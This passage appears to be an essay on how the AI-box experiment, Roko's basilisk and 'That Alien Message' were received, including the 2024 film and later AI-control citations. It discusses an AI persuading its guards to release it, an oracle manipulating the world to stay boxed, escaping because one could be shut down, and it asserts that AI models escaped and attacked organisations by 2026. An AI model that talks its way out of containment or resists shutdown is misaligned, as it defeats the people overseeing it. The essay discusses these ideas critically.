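A joke in the comic's hidden caption, mocking people who took Roko's basilisk seriously, drew more attention than the box. The basilisk, an idea posted on LessWrong in 2010, was that a future AI might torture people who had known it could exist but had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky had deleted the post and banned discussion of it for years, which made it famous. Much of *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, LessWrong's thread on the comic, was about the basilisk. One member regretted that many people would first hear of the AI-box experiment alongside an unimportant, highly speculative idea presented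 to them as something to mock.

In a comment on the comic's AI, Yudkowsky said an oracle would be badly designed if it was so determined to stay in its box that it manipulated events outside, because it might set up another AI to keep it there.

The basilisk also interested scholars of religion. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a journal article that considers such thought experiments as implicit religion, cites a comment by Yudkowsky from this thread, along with RationalWiki and a Slate article about the basilisk.

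### A reputation built on secret games

In its article *AI-Box Experiment*, RationalWiki, a website that criticises pseudoscience, says Yudkowsky beat "his own acolytes" but lost to outsiders, and accuses him of still treating the unpublished record as evidence for his view of AI. It suggests the games may show only how convincing his ideas are to people who already believe them.

This charge is weak as it stands. Yudkowsky played Russell and McFadzean because they disagreed with him about boxing, and the same article elsewhere calls his gatekeepers "random people who challenge Yudkowsky".

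RationalWiki has a better complaint about his official page, which lists his first two wins but neither of his two losses. Yudkowsky wasn't hiding the losses. He reported them himself in 2008 and said he had never got around to adding the later games. But anyone who read only the official page saw a perfect record. Almost three years after Yudkowsky reported the losses, Arepo (2011), in *AI in a box*, told a forum for utilitarians that the gatekeeper had let the AI out in both experiments. Arepo didn't usually have much time for Yudkowsky, but found the experiment very interesting.

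RationalWiki also doubts that greater intelligence makes persuasion easier, and suggests trying to convince a two-year-old that they don't want a cookie. The example illustrates that an argument works only if the listener can follow it. But adults get toddlers to do many things without arguing, and a superintelligence could presumably choose words to suit its guard.

Garret suspected that Yudkowsky had faked his wins, and called the games "a pretty clever way to draw attention to your cause." The games did draw attention, but they would have done so even if the wins were honest.

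A defender on Explain xkcd replied that Yudkowsky had chosen opponents who argued against him and whose identities people could verify, and that they agreed he had won. The defender added that even one success is good evidence against anyone who says no AI could possibly convince them. Other defenders relied on Yudkowsky's word. When an anonymous LessWrong member guessed at his method in *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011), someone replied by quoting his assurance that he had bribed nobody and used no special trick. But another LessWrong reader pointed out that people who think Yudkowsky is a crank will find it more likely that he lied than that he won. This reader wrote that wins by other players helped, but still wanted "something I can literally cite."

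Even if every win was honest, the record does not show that Yudkowsky could talk anyone into anything. Russell Wallace, who kept the AI in its box, said he had taken the question seriously but was never close to releasing it. Shulman, who released it, wrote that the games show neither "that Eliezer is inhumanly persuasive nor that AI boxing won't work."

### The story retold

"That Alien Message" drew less attention than the games. Alicorn (2019) turned it into *Starwink*, a novelette of about 8,800 words. A LessWrong reader recommended Yudkowsky's story alongside Greg Egan's "Crystal Nights", "a similar story told from the other perspective." In Egan's story, a billionaire breeds intelligent creatures in a simulated world to do research for him, which is closer to Cannell's plan than to Yudkowsky's story. A commenter had already mentioned "Crystal Nights" in the 2010 thread, paraphrasing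 a line about needing workers.

Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice* (1968) is a useful contrast to Yudkowsky's story. SFRA Review's *Review of His Master's Voice and Return from the Stars* (2021) describes one of its themes as the limits of science's ability to understand the universe. Lem's scientists study a signal from space and never learn what it means, while those in Yudkowsky's story work out the physics of another universe from a few pictures, but in both cases the author decided how much the message would reveal.

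The YouTube channel Rational Animations released a film, also called *That Alien Message*, on 7 September 2024. Arthur Frost adapted the text and Yudkowsky reviewed it. The film follows the original plot but makes several significant changes.

| | Story (2008) | Film (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| General relativity from a falling apple | Yudkowsky's main example | left out |
| Why humanity wants to escape | no reason given | the aliens could shut the simulation down |
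| Wait for a way to reply | about a million years | about 3,000 years |
| How humanity gets network access | it carefully persuades the aliens | the aliens decide it would be a really good idea |
| Time until humanity can act outside | half a billion years, or three alien days | a million years, or about three alien hours, then three more days |

By leaving out the apple, the film drops the claim that physicists had attacked most. It also supplies the motive that the story lacks. An AI might share that motive, since it can't achieve most goals once someone switches it off. But the film covers persuasion even less than the story does.

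By the film's figures, a million years on Earth take 167 minutes outside, so the humans think about three billion times faster than the aliens. That is a twentieth of the original ratio. The humans therefore have about 180,000 years, instead of 3.5 million, in the half-hour when they learn to talk and gain network access. This makes little difference to the plot. The film's claim that each bit "can at most halve your uncertainty" is a more serious change, because Yudkowsky's limit applies to what one can expect from a bit, not to every bit.

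In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *That Alien Message The Animation*, one commenter called the story really fun but "a really bad analogy for AI risk." The commenter argued that the humans in the story have a whole universe's worth of computing power and can run physical experiments, whereas an AI has only the scraps people give it. The commenter also thought that real guards would have learned from earlier AIs. The guards' first message would warn that the last people they contacted had attacked their internet, and that they were now watching every move.

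A defender agreed that the analogy was poor but called the story a "semi-reasonable intuition pump" for why a very superhuman AI with the wrong goals would be dangerous. This defence drops most of the analogy, since it doesn't depend on guards behaving like the aliens. The commenter's imagined warning also seems more realistic after 2026, when companies did learn from models that had broken out and attacked other organisations.

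### Who cites them now

LessWrong has long recommended *That Alien Message* to newcomers, and at least seven of its welcome threads from December 2011 to January 2017 link to the story. Yudkowsky linked to it in his December 2008 posts about AIs that improve themselves, and in 2023 someone linked to it while collecting depictions of the speed gap between AIs and humans. Critics also cite it. titotal's post disputing the claim about the apple has 150 points on LessWrong, slightly more than the film's 144.

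Of the 60 highest-scoring posts and comments that link to the story, only two date from 2025. One, from January, discusses the cautious assumptions behind AI control, a field that seeks ways to use AI models safely even if they try to get around the safeguards. The other, from November, presents a theory of consciousness. So control researchers still refer to the story, but they ask how to limit what an untrustworthy AI can do instead of assuming it will escape.

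The comic still has readers. People left three comments on Explain xkcd's page about it in March 2025, two of them about the basilisk and none about boxing. By 2026, people arguing about containment could cite real escapes instead of Yudkowsky's games, although no guard had agreed to release the models in those cases.
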